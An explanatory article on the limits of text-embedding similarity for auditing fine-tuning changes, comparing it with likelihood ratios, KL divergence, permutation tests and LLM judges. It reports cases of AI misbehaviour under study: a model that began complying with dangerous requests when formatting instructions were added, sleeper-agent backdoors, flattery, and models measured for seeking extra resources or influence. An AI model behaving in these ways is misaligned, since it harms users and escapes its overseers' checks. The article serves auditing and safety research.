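# Why off-the-shelf text embeddings mislead about how fine-tuning changed a model

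## What text embeddings measure and what fine-tuning changes

A text embedding is a vector, a list of usually several hundred to several thousand numbers, that represents a piece of text. A neural network called an encoder computes it, and developers train encoders to give related texts vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of relatedness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Search engines use embeddings to match questions with documents, and analysts use them to sort large collections of text by subject.

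Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes how the model answers. People often use embeddings to study these changes, either by comparing the model's old answers with its new ones or by searching the training set for examples that resemble a new behavior. The embeddings usually come from an off-the-shelf encoder trained for search. This method takes little compute and needs no access to the model's weights. It is less clear whether it shows what fine-tuning did, because the encoder is a separate network and fine-tuning the model doesn't change it.

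### Two checkpoints and a training set

An investigator typically has two checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) and the data used to train one into the other. The base model is the checkpoint from before that training, and the fine-tuned model is the checkpoint from after it. The investigator wants to know what changed and which training examples caused the change.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied a case of this kind that arose during the normal production of OLMo 2 7B, an open language model. After preference training, the model complied with some dangerous requests if the user added harmless formatting instructions. It had refused such requests before the training, according to *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, an account of the same research by the interpretability company Goodfire. This is a behaviour change, meaning a difference between the models before and after training in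 the probability of some kind of output on some set of prompts. It results from an internal change, which is a difference in the weights or in what the two networks compute from the same input.

Investigators can measure such changes with the models themselves. A text's log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability a model gives it. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an answer's log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 has a log-likelihood of ln 0.05, or about −3.0. Investigators can compute the same answer's log-likelihood under both checkpoints, which lets them detect a shift in its probability even if neither model would write it.

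An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position while predicting the next token. It depends on both the model's weights and the text so far, so the same sentence gives different activations in the base and fine-tuned models. Researchers can subtract one model's activations from the other's, or compare sets of activations with scores such as centred kernel alignment (CKA).

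A gradient has one entry per weight and gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, so training moves the weights in the opposite direction. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) defines the gradient of a single example, a prompt $x$ with an answer $y$, as $\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x,y;\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the weights and $\ell$ is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens given the prompt. Apart from its sign and the step size, this gradient is the update that the example would contribute at that point in training.

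That loss is the one behind supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example answers and raises the log-likelihood of each. For cases where people can say which of two answers is better, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each DPO example holds a prompt $x$, an accepted answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Write $\Delta(y)$ for the log-likelihood of an answer $y$ under the model in training minus its log-likelihood under a frozen reference model, normally the checkpoint at which DPO starts. The loss is then

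$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from the reference. The loss falls when the accepted answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

### How an encoder learns what counts as similar

An encoder has a different training objective. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build a family of encoders still in use in late 2026. They start from a language model, append an end-of-text marker to the input, and use the last layer's activation at that marker as the embedding. The largest version produces one vector of 4,096 numbers for a text of up to 32,000 tokens. Combining many token vectors into one is called pooling, and there are other ways to do it. In *NV-Embed* (2024), a team at NVIDIA got better results from a small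 learned attention layer than from averaging over the tokens or using the last one. With any of these methods, a single vector represents the whole of a long answer, including any one flattering sentence in it.

The training is contrastive. Each item holds a query $q$, a document $d^+$ that is relevant to it, and other texts that are not (the negatives). With $s$ for cosine similarity, the loss for one item has the form

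$$-\log \frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau} + \sum_{\text{negatives}} e^{s/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. To bring the loss down, the encoder's weights must shift so that the relevant pair moves together and the negatives move apart. The negatives include documents that are hard to tell from a relevant one, along with the other queries and documents in the same batch. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write about 150 million text pairs for tasks such as retrieval and matching translations, then continued training on about 12 million selected pairs.

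The training pairs define what counts as "relevant", and a document that refutes a claim is often a good result for a search about that claim. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested encoders with queries that asked for arguments either supporting or attacking a claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but the wrong side. (If the corpus held equal numbers of each, a retriever that always got the topic right and chose the side at random would score 50%.) Further contrastive training, with opposite-side arguments as the negatives, cut this error to 2%. However, on one validation set, the share of results on the right side but the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Developers can evidently choose what kind of similarity an encoder measures, and for off-the-shelf encoders they have mostly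 chosen similarity of topic.

Negation causes the same problem on a smaller scale. In a single, fairly ordinary example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about grant funding differ only by the words "very well", and their embeddings from the encoder SONAR have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raises the similarity to 0.98.

Text embeddings also respond strongly to topic when the property of interest is a behaviour such as hedging or rambling, which can occur in a text on any subject. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched a collection with the query "model stuck in repetitive loop". Ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops instead of one that repeated itself. They also told an instruction-following encoder to represent the reasoning style of worked maths solutions, but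 the resulting clusters were about money, time and counting objects.

### Comparing outputs and matching training data

People use embeddings in two ways to study what fine-tuning changed, and each needs its own justification. In output comparison, an investigator gives the original and fine-tuned models the same prompts, embeds their answers and measures how far the new answers are from the old ones. In data matching, the investigator takes a text that shows the changed behaviour and ranks the training examples by their similarity to it, hoping that the nearest ones caused the change. Data matching is a form of attribution, which means scoring training examples by how much each contributed to a behaviour change.

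A comparison of outputs does depend on the studied models, because they generated the texts. Different weights produce different answers, and the encoder may detect the difference. But it cannot detect a change that doesn't appear in the sampled text. For example, the probability of a harmful answer could rise from one in a million to one in a thousand without that answer appearing in the sample.

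Data matching lacks even that indirect link. The training examples existed before the fine-tuned model did, and the text that shows the behaviour may come from the model or could have been written by hand by an investigator. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, set out the assumptions behind different methods. A gradient method estimates, to a first approximation, how including a training example changes a prediction. A similarity method assumes that an example influenced a prediction if the two are close in some feature space. When the features come from an external encoder, this is an assumption about a network that took no part in the training. Good results in output comparison don't support this assumption, because an encoder may correctly show that a model's answers have become more flattering and still point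 to the wrong training data.

### What the cosine leaves out

Write $e(a)$ for the embedding of a text $a$. The score is

$$\cos(e(a),e(b)) = \frac{e(a)\cdot e(b)}{\lVert e(a)\rVert\,\lVert e(b)\rVert}$$

and it depends on two texts and the encoder's own fixed weights. The formula has no term for the studied model's weights $\theta$, for the loss that drove the training or for the direction of the update. Suppose one team trains a Llama model on a dataset for a single pass, and another trains an OLMo model on it for ten. The cosine between a given training example and a given test text is the same for both teams. It is also the same for a model that never trained on the data at all. The objective drops out as well. One paragraph can serve as an SFT answer, in which case training raises its probability, or as the rejected answer in a DPO pair, in which case training pushes it down relative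 to the accepted one. Its embedding is identical in both roles.

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) tested this objection in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*. They ranked training examples by relevance to a prediction, once using a well-trained classifier and once using a copy with random weights. A valid relevance score should give two different rankings, because the two models reach their predictions differently. Similarity between raw inputs doesn't depend on the model, so it gives the same ranking both times and fails the test. Cosine similarity from an external encoder would fail for the same reason.

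Plain similarity leaves out terms that matter even in very simple models. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used logistic regression to compare plain similarity with an influence function, which estimates how one training example alters a prediction. The influence formula contains the similarity of the training and test inputs, along with a factor for how badly the model fits the training example and another for the curvature of the loss. Without the fit factor, the score overstated the influence of many training examples, because an example the model already fits well changes the model little, however closely it resembles the test case. Plain similarity also missed examples that made predictions worse.

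DPO makes the gap easy to see, because a pair's effect depends on a label that need not appear in the text. Take an invented pair. The prompt is "I spent a year on this novel. Is it ready to send to agents?" Answer A is "Yes, it's ready. Send it out this week." Answer B is "Not yet. The middle third needs cutting first." Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-likelihoods, and let $m$ be the margin by which the model in training already favours B over A, relative to the reference and scaled by $\beta$. The gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive gives these updates, apart from the learning rate:

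- B accepted: $\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(g_B - g_A)$
- A accepted: $\beta\,\sigma(m)\,(g_A - g_B)$

At the first step the model still equals its reference, so $m = 0$, both weights are $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, and swapping the labels exactly reverses the update. At later steps the two updates still point in opposite directions but differ in size. At $m = 2$ the pair has a weight of 0.12 if B is the accepted answer and 0.88 if A is, because the model already favours B and needs a larger correction to favour A.

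Suppose an investigator embeds the prompt and both answers as one text and compares it with a flattering output from the fine-tuned model. If the cosine is 0.6 when B is the accepted answer, it is also 0.6 when A is, because the text is the same. Yet one labelling trains the model to flatter and the other trains it not to. An investigator who deletes high-scoring pairs would delete this one in both cases, and in one of them would remove a pair that reduced flattery. Some file formats put the accepted answer first or write "chosen" and "rejected" into the text, so the vector moves a little when the labels swap. But the encoder was not trained to make that movement reflect the reversal of the update.

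In the OLMo 2 case, Xiao and Aranguri removed the pairs that their method ranked highest and retrained the model, which reduced the harmful compliance by 63%. When they instead kept the pairs and switched the labels, without changing the text of the prompts or answers, the reduction was 78%.

### Subtracting the two answers

One repair is to embed the two answers separately and subtract. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses the vector $e(r_A) - e(r_B)$ for a pair of responses and keeps the label as a separate variable. Subtracting in the order of the labels, $e(y_w) - e(y_l)$, gives a vector that changes sign when the labels swap, as the DPO update does. It should also cancel much of what the two answers share, especially their topic. This helps because DPO learns from the difference between the answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an attempt to improve preference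 data by using stronger models to write the answers. The change brought no benefit, probably because accepted and rejected answers had both become too good to differ in any useful way. The difference vector needs to be compared with another difference vector, for instance the embedding of the fine-tuned model's answer minus that of the base model's answer to the same prompt.

Movva and colleagues broke these differences between embeddings down into a few readable features for each dataset and used the features to predict which answer people had preferred. The average AUC, a measure of ranking accuracy on which 0.5 is chance, was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained for the job. So the differences carry a fair amount of information about style and content. But the researchers had first filtered out questions with objectively correct answers, because text embeddings are unlikely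 to encode correctness. If two proofs differ only by one wrong sign, subtracting their embeddings may leave almost nothing. Subtraction restores the sign of the label, but it adds no information about the model, so the difference vector for the novel pair is the same whether the model already flatters everyone or has never done so.

### When a score without the model can still work

An embedding score may correlate with a model's behavior even if its formula doesn't include the model, because encoders and language models both learn from human writing and pick up some of the same regularities. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites earlier measurements of this on GPT-3. The model's surprisal at a word (its negative log-probability) correlated with the similarity between the word and its context at −0.46 using GloVe word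 vectors and −0.61 using fastText, both of which were made without GPT-3. These correlations are with one model's predictions, and a difference between two models is harder to track because whatever the base model already predicted from context cancels out.

Attribution methods that use the model sometimes do better than methods that ignore it, and sometimes worse. BM25, a standard search score, counts shared words, gives rare ones more weight and uses no neural network. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), it beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. Another check by Hanawa and colleagues measured how often the training example ranked most relevant belonged to the class that the model predicted. It did so 67% of the time for the cosine between raw inputs, which ignores the model. Among methods that use the model, the rate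 was 37% for influence functions and 99.6% for the cosine between gradients. Researchers therefore have to check embedding similarity against the change itself to know whether it helps in a given case.

One direct check comes from *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026). The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on replies that reflected a particular belief, then measured how far the model had shifted towards replies expressing that belief on questionnaire items outside the training set. They used the encoder text-embedding-3-large to measure resemblance, meaning how much closer the belief's reply was to the training replies than its five rivals were. The model did shift on these items, but resemblance explained only 6.5% of the variance in the shift over 360 combinations of fine-tuned model and item. This was a control analysis, meant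 to show that the effect went beyond similar text, and the trained belief's replies were only slightly closer to the training data than the others. The average similarity to the nearest training reply was 0.475 for the trained belief and 0.425 for the others. Embeddings might well explain more of the shift on a test set closer to the training data.

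## Comparing a model's outputs before and after fine-tuning with text embeddings

Comparing outputs takes more than embedding one answer from each model, because a language model's answers vary from one sample to the next even when its weights stay the same. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, set out a procedure that allows for this variation and works for any change to a model or its prompt. For two checkpoints it goes roughly like this:

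1. Fix a set of prompts and the sampling settings, and use the same ones for both models.
2. Draw several answers to each prompt from the base model and as many from the fine-tuned model.
3. Embed every answer with the same encoder.
4. For each prompt, measure the similarity between the base model's answers and the fine-tuned model's answers.
5. Measure the similarity among repeated answers from the same model, which gives a noise baseline.

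A similarity of 0.85 between the two models' outputs means little without the baseline. If two answers from the base model are also 0.85 similar on average, the encoder may have detected only ordinary variation.

### Why one answer per prompt is not enough

Suppose the base model refuses a request with probability 98%, and fine-tuning lowers this to 60%. The fine-tuned model now complies 20 times as often, but its most likely answer is still a refusal. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, so it can return the same refusal, word for word, from both models, and the similarity between their embeddings is then exactly 1. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out more generally in *Model Equality Testing* that greedy decoding only checks whether the most likely next tokens match.

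Sampling exposes the change quickly. The chance that ten sampled answers from the fine-tuned model are all refusals is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. (The KL divergence between the two refuse-or-comply distributions, a measure of how far apart they are, is 0.42.)

The same example shows why the baseline should include both models. Assume that the encoder gives two refusals a similarity of 0.9, two compliant answers also 0.9, and a refusal and a compliant answer 0.7. The average similarities are then:

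| Answers compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Base with base | 0.892 |
| Base with fine-tuned | 0.819 |
| Fine-tuned with fine-tuned | 0.804 |

The fine-tuned model has become less consistent, so its answers resemble the base model's answers more than they resemble each other. An investigator who used only the fine-tuned model's answers to set the noise baseline would conclude that nothing had changed.

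### A two-sample test

The energy distance combines the three averages into one number. Let $X$ and $X'$ be the embeddings of two independent answers from the base model, $Y$ and $Y'$ those of two from the fine-tuned model, and $d$ a distance between embeddings. Then

$$\mathcal{E} = 2\,\mathbb{E}[d(X,Y)] - \mathbb{E}[d(X,X')] - \mathbb{E}[d(Y,Y')]$$

With cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity), the refusal example gives 2 × 0.181 − 0.108 − 0.196, or 0.058. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the statistic Gao and colleagues use, has the same structure but starts from a similarity function instead of a distance. If that function is cosine similarity, the two statistics are equal.

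With cosine distance, both measures reduce to the squared distance between the two models' average embeddings, once every embedding is scaled to length 1. They would therefore be zero if fine-tuning made the answers more uniform without moving their average. Euclidean distance avoids this problem because the energy distance is then zero only when the two distributions of embeddings are the same. The choice is easy to overlook because the permutation code published with *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) uses cosine distance by default.

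A permutation test shows whether a value such as 0.058 is larger than chance would produce. The investigator pools both models' answers to a prompt, shuffles them into two groups of the original sizes and computes the energy distance again. If the models answer alike, the labels "base" and "fine-tuned" are arbitrary and the real value should look like the shuffled ones. After $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

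$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled values at least as large as the real one}}{1 + B}$$

When there are many prompts, the investigator shuffles separately within each prompt and averages the distances, so that differences between prompts don't count as differences between models. Shuffling needs no new answers, and generating answers is usually the step that takes the most compute.

Rauba and colleagues note that a high p-value means only that the test detected no shift in the chosen similarity score, and that the models' full distributions of text may still differ.

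A low p-value is also less informative here than in the setting many of these tests were designed for, in which a customer can't see a provider's model and wants to know if it has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), for example, tests the null hypothesis that the weights are identical, which someone who holds both checkpoints already knows is false. Fine-tuning also changes a model's outputs on subjects far from the training data. After Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on code for 42 steps, more than half the time their test detected a difference in how the model continued Wikipedia articles.

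The more useful questions are how large the shift is and on which prompts it occurs. A control that has gone through similar training also helps. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice and compared them with copies fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions. This separates the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning in general. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) instead widens the null hypothesis to include variation caused by irrelevant changes to a prompt's wording.

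### Shifts that embeddings detect

The best evidence for output embeddings comes from changes of subject matter. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, used them to place whole models on a map. For each model $i$ they average the embeddings of its answers to each of $m$ prompts and stack the averages as the rows of a matrix $\bar X_i$. The distance between two models is

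$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{m}\lVert \bar X_i - \bar X_j \rVert_F$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A standard technique called multidimensional scaling then gives each model a few coordinates that reproduce these distances as closely as possible.

They tested this on 50 fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, each trained on 500 question-and-answer pairs from Yahoo! Answers. Only half the models were trained on any questions about politics and government. On ten politics prompts, with one answer per prompt, the two groups separated on the map. A model's position also correlated with the amount of politics data in its training set (Kendall's τ = 0.42). On ten prompts about subjects that none of the models had trained on, the correlation was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. A classifier needed about 50 of these off-topic prompts to do as well as it did with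 ten on-topic ones.

This is a favourable case, because the researchers knew which subject to ask about and had labelled models to train the classifier on. Someone who has two checkpoints and doesn't know what changed has neither advantage, and randomly chosen prompts may be mostly off-topic. The method also extends beyond subject matter. In a collection of 58 models, Helm and colleagues predicted a model's toxicity and bias from its nearest neighbour on the map. Given enough prompts, this was more accurate than predicting from the models related to it by fine-tuning or merging.

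Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, followed 99 simulated members of the US Congress from 2018 to 2024. Each was the same 8-billion-parameter model, given the real politician's most relevant tweets up to the date of questioning. Twice a year, the researchers sampled 25 answers to each of 100 questions per subject and used permutation tests to check for shifts. On public health, the largest shifts clustered around the first two years of COVID-19 (τ = 0.51). The pattern was weaker and not statistically significant for general politics (0.34), and absent for candy and chocolate (0.01).

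The weights never changed in this study, so it shows that embeddings can track a change in what a model talks about, whatever the cause. The noise baseline is also worth running as a check on the test itself, because in simulations the single-agent test had a false positive rate of 5–10%, compared with a nominal rate of 5%.

Results for changes of style are less consistent. Rauba and colleagues asked models a healthcare question with and without an instruction to play a role. GPT-4's answers shifted significantly when it played a comedian but not when it played a doctor or a nurse, as one would expect. With Gemma-2-9B, the doctor and nurse roles produced significant shifts and the comedian role did not. The researchers take this as a sign that smaller models are less consistent. The test depends on a limited number of samples and one encoder, so some of these results may also be noise.

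A switch of language is another obvious change, but how far it moves an embedding depends on the encoder. Developers often train encoders to give translations similar embeddings, as Zhang and colleagues did for Qwen3 Embedding. If fine-tuning made a model answer English questions in French, the embeddings of its answers might therefore move less than a reader would expect.

Embeddings are designed to be insensitive to wording, which is a disadvantage when the aim is to detect any change at all. In another experiment, Rauba and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with other models on a fixed prompt, and only two of the replacements gave significantly different answers. Gao and colleagues compared 13 models using a much cruder similarity function, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same character. It distinguished every pair in every trial, apart from some pairs within the Llama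 family. The two studies used different prompts and sample sizes, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an encoder can discard differences that plain text comparison retains.

Even comparing the text directly misses small changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) made 290 slightly altered models by fine-tuning, pruning or adding noise to the weights. Gao and colleagues' text comparison test separated them from the originals with an AUC of 0.670, where 0.5 is chance. A test that used the probabilities of a single output token reached 0.915.

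### Changes on a few prompts

Averaging can hide a large change if it affects only a few prompts. Suppose that two models' answers have a similarity of 0.90 on most prompts, which is also the noise baseline, and that fine-tuning lowers it to 0.60 on 3% of them. The mean becomes

$$0.97 \times 0.90 + 0.03 \times 0.60 = 0.891$$

If similarity has a standard deviation of 0.08 across prompts, a fall in its mean from 0.900 to 0.891 is hard to detect with 100 prompts, because the standard error of the mean is 0.008, about as large as the fall. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error drops to 0.0025 and the fall becomes detectable. But this small fall could come from a severe change on 30 prompts or a trivial one on all 1,000.

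Kaplan found a similar problem with a different kind of score. In a preliminary run, he tested a fine-tuned model on seven dimensions of alignment. The overall score did not change, although the model had shifted clearly on two of them.

Looking at prompts individually solves this problem. An investigator can subtract each prompt's similarity between models from its noise baseline, sort the results from largest to smallest, and read the answers at the top of the list. In the example, the 30 affected prompts would stand out.

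Formal tests on individual prompts need more samples. With 1,000 tests at the usual 5% level, about 50 will come out significant by chance. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00005. Five answers from each model can never reach that, because ten answers can be split into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. Ten answers from each model allow 92,378 splits, which is enough. Using the ranking to select suspicious prompts and then drawing fresh samples for those alone may require fewer samples overall.

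An even finer approach scores each answer separately. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) describes a method for finding models with hidden behaviours that appear only in deployment. It averages the embeddings of known safe answers, then flags any new answer whose embedding is much farther from this average than the safe answers' embeddings usually are. This can catch a rare answer if the encoder places it far from the safe ones.

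### Negation, stance and numbers

Some important changes to a model's outputs barely move their embeddings. Cosine similarity can also be unreliable for mathematical reasons. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck et al., 2024) showed that some training methods leave the cosine similarities of the learned vectors arbitrary, even though their dot products are well defined. According to *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026), this problem affects models trained with dot products but disappears when the vectors have length 1 during training. Encoders trained on cosine similarity therefore largely avoid it. The geometry of encoders still varies, and *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) gives a simple test of whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given encoder.

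The most important blind spots here come from what encoders learn. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces the problem with negation to how encoders learn a word's meaning from its context, since words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) covers 20 retrieval models. Those that embed each text separately did poorly on every type of negation, except Sentence-T5, whose developers trained it for similarity of meaning. Models that read both texts together mostly did well.

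*ArguAgent* (2026) reports the same problem in grouping students by their opinions for a classroom tool. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small gave "Objects DO change shape" and "Objects DON'T change shape" a high similarity score. The developers found a language model more reliable for telling the two positions apart.

Stance is harder, because two texts can disagree without either containing a "not". In tests by Sparacino and colleagues, Qwen3-Embedding-8B often retrieved arguments for the wrong side, and the wording of the query had little effect. Deleting the word that named the side, such as "supporting", changed the similarity to the wrong-side arguments by only 0.036 on average. Adding a second model that reads the query and the argument together lowered the error by just 1.2 percentage points. So the good results of such models on explicit negation don't necessarily carry over to stance.

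Text embeddings barely reflect differences between numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 encoders a question such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" and two answers that differed only in the figure, 20% or 5%. The encoders placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. Qwen3-Embedding-8B was correct about 70% of the time on single-digit percentages, but only 52% on four-digit whole numbers. If fine-tuning led a model to recommend 2,000 mg of a drug instead of 200 mg and changed nothing else, an embedding comparison would probably show almost no difference.

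The stance results are the closest evidence for refusal and compliance. A refusal often repeats the subject of the request, so it shares much of its vocabulary with a compliant answer. But a flat refusal is short and formulaic, so it should be fairly easy to separate from a page of instructions. Mixed answers are likely to be harder, such as one that opens with a warning and then gives the dangerous details.

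Despite these retrieval results, a permutation test can still detect some of these changes. Both models answer the same prompt, so the topic stays roughly constant, and the test can detect a small shift if it is consistent enough. If one model always wrote "Objects do change shape" and the other always wrote "Objects don't change shape", the test would separate them however close the two vectors were. But real answers also vary in length, wording and choice of examples, which makes a change of stance harder to detect.

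A blind spot also distorts the apparent size of a change. In the refusal example, an encoder that gave refusals and compliant answers a similarity of 0.7 produced an energy distance of 0.058. If the encoder had given them a similarity of 0.88, the same change in the model would have produced a distance of 0.006, a tenth as large. A small embedding distance is therefore poor evidence that a change is small or harmless.

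### Using a classifier or a judge instead

When an investigator knows which behaviour to look for, measuring it directly is usually better than comparing embeddings. For example, a classifier or an LLM judge (a language model that scores text against written instructions) can label each answer as a refusal or not. Differences in length and phrasing then affect the result only if they cause labelling errors.

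Kaplan's study shows how to compare models using labeled replies, with proper error estimates. He used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the classifier, and its refuse-or-comply labels agreed with reviewers on 71 of 72 answers. He sampled every model twice to measure how much its score varies when the model hasn't changed. On questions about whether a model seeks extra resources or influence for itself, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The classifier accounted for only 2–16% of the variability in comparisons between models, so asking more questions would improve precision more than finding a better classifier.

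He also calculated the smallest change he could detect 80% of the time with each set of questions. For 35 harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 percentage points, depending on the models compared. With a set of that size, a fall in refusals from 98% to 60% would be easy to detect, but a fall to 90% could go unnoticed, so failing to detect a change does not show that nothing changed.

LLM judges can also recognise that two differently worded texts mean the same thing. In an experiment from *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), guesses about a hidden topic were scored by both an LLM judge and embeddings, on roughly a five-point scale. When the topic was the Oracle of Delphi and the guess was "Pythia", the name of its priestess, the judge gave 5 and the embedding score was 2.73. When the topic was the halo effect in marketing and the guess was "Halo", the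 judge gave 1 and the embedding score was 3.54. These are among the largest disagreements, and the two methods gave similar overall trends.

A judge has its own biases, and some are easy to control. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a judge that sees a prompt, an answer from each model and a description of a behaviour that may differ between them. It picks the answer that shows the behaviour more strongly, or neither. The researchers don't tell it which model they expect to show the behaviour, and they put the answers in random order.

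Even an accurate judge can only assess the answers it receives. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on data in which 75% of the medical advice was harmful, then measured how often the model declined to seek extra resources or influence. When the model reasoned before answering, its rate was within about 1 percentage point of that of the control trained on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it was 30 points lower. Text embeddings of the same answers would have the same limitation, so sampling under more than one setting is worthwhile with either method.

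Embeddings are most useful when nobody has yet named a behaviour to look for, because they don't require a written definition of one. They can also rank thousands of prompts by how far the embeddings of the answers moved. If a model had started to recommend a particular brand, an embedding comparison might reveal the change, but a judge asked only about refusals would miss it.

Language models can do this exploratory work too. In a baseline that Jiang and colleagues adapted from earlier research, a model lists how one system's answers differ from another's, and similar findings are then grouped. Unlike an embedding distance, this method describes the difference in words, but it requires the model to read many pairs of long answers. An investigator can combine the two by using embeddings to choose the prompts with the largest shifts, asking a language model to describe what changed there,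 and then having a judge test each description on fresh prompts. The fresh set should also include prompts whose answers shifted little in the embeddings, since the encoder may be unable to detect the change.

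## Measuring the change with likelihoods

Someone who holds both checkpoints doesn't have to rely on sampled answers, and can instead compute how probable each model makes any chosen answer.

### Log-probability ratios and KL divergence

Call the base model $p_0$ and the fine-tuned model $p_1$. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the log-probability ratio at token $t$ is

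$$r_t = \log p_1(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Both models receive the same prompt and the same preceding tokens, so any difference comes from the weights. Adding up the ratios gives $R(y) = \sum_t r_t$, the change in the whole answer's log-likelihood. If it is positive, fine-tuning made the answer more probable. (When DPO starts from the base model, $R(y)$ is the $\Delta(y)$ in its loss.)

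The KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the base model is the average of $R$ over answers drawn from the fine-tuned model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_1}[R(y)]$$

In the earlier example, the probability of a refusal falls from 0.98 to 0.60. If refusing and complying are the only two outcomes, $R$ is ln(0.60/0.98) = −0.491 for a refusal and ln(0.40/0.02) = 2.996 for compliance. The KL divergence is 0.60 × (−0.491) + 0.40 × 2.996, or about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A refusal is still the more likely outcome under both models.

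The result depends on which model's answers we average over. Using the base model's answers instead gives $\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_1)$, which is 0.42 here, as reported in the previous section.

Real models spread their probability over many wordings of a refusal. The KL divergence over full answers is never smaller than the one over the two labels, so it is at least 0.90. But a fall in the log-likelihood of one refusal doesn't prove that the model refuses less, because the probability may have moved to another wording.

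The obvious way to estimate the divergence is to sample answers from the fine-tuned model and average $R$. This is noisy. In the example $R$ has a standard deviation of 1.7, so ten answers give a standard error of 0.54. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) replaces the ratio at each sampled token with the exact divergence over all possible next tokens:

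$$\sum_{v} p_1(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{p_1(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_0(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The models compute these probabilities anyway, and using them lowers the estimate's variance while keeping it unbiased. If the first token determined whether the model refuses, this sum would give 0.90 without any sampling.

Some researchers compare the models only on the first token of the response. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) takes the ten tokens that the fine-tuned model scores highest, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 and computes the divergence over them. This suits questions with one-word answers, but it would miss the change in a model that still opens with a warning and now goes on to give the dangerous details.

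### Which text to score

The base model's own answers show what has become less likely. In the example, ten of these answers have an 82% chance of all being refusals. Each refusal has an $R$ of −0.491, which means that refusals have lost nearly two fifths of their probability, a drop that the text alone would not reveal. The base model's answers rarely include the new behaviour, so they don't show where the probability went.

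Answers from the fine-tuned model do include it, and compliant ones have a large positive $R$. But scoring these answers misses behaviour that the model has dropped. If fine-tuning removed a safety warning, few or none of the answers will contain one to score.

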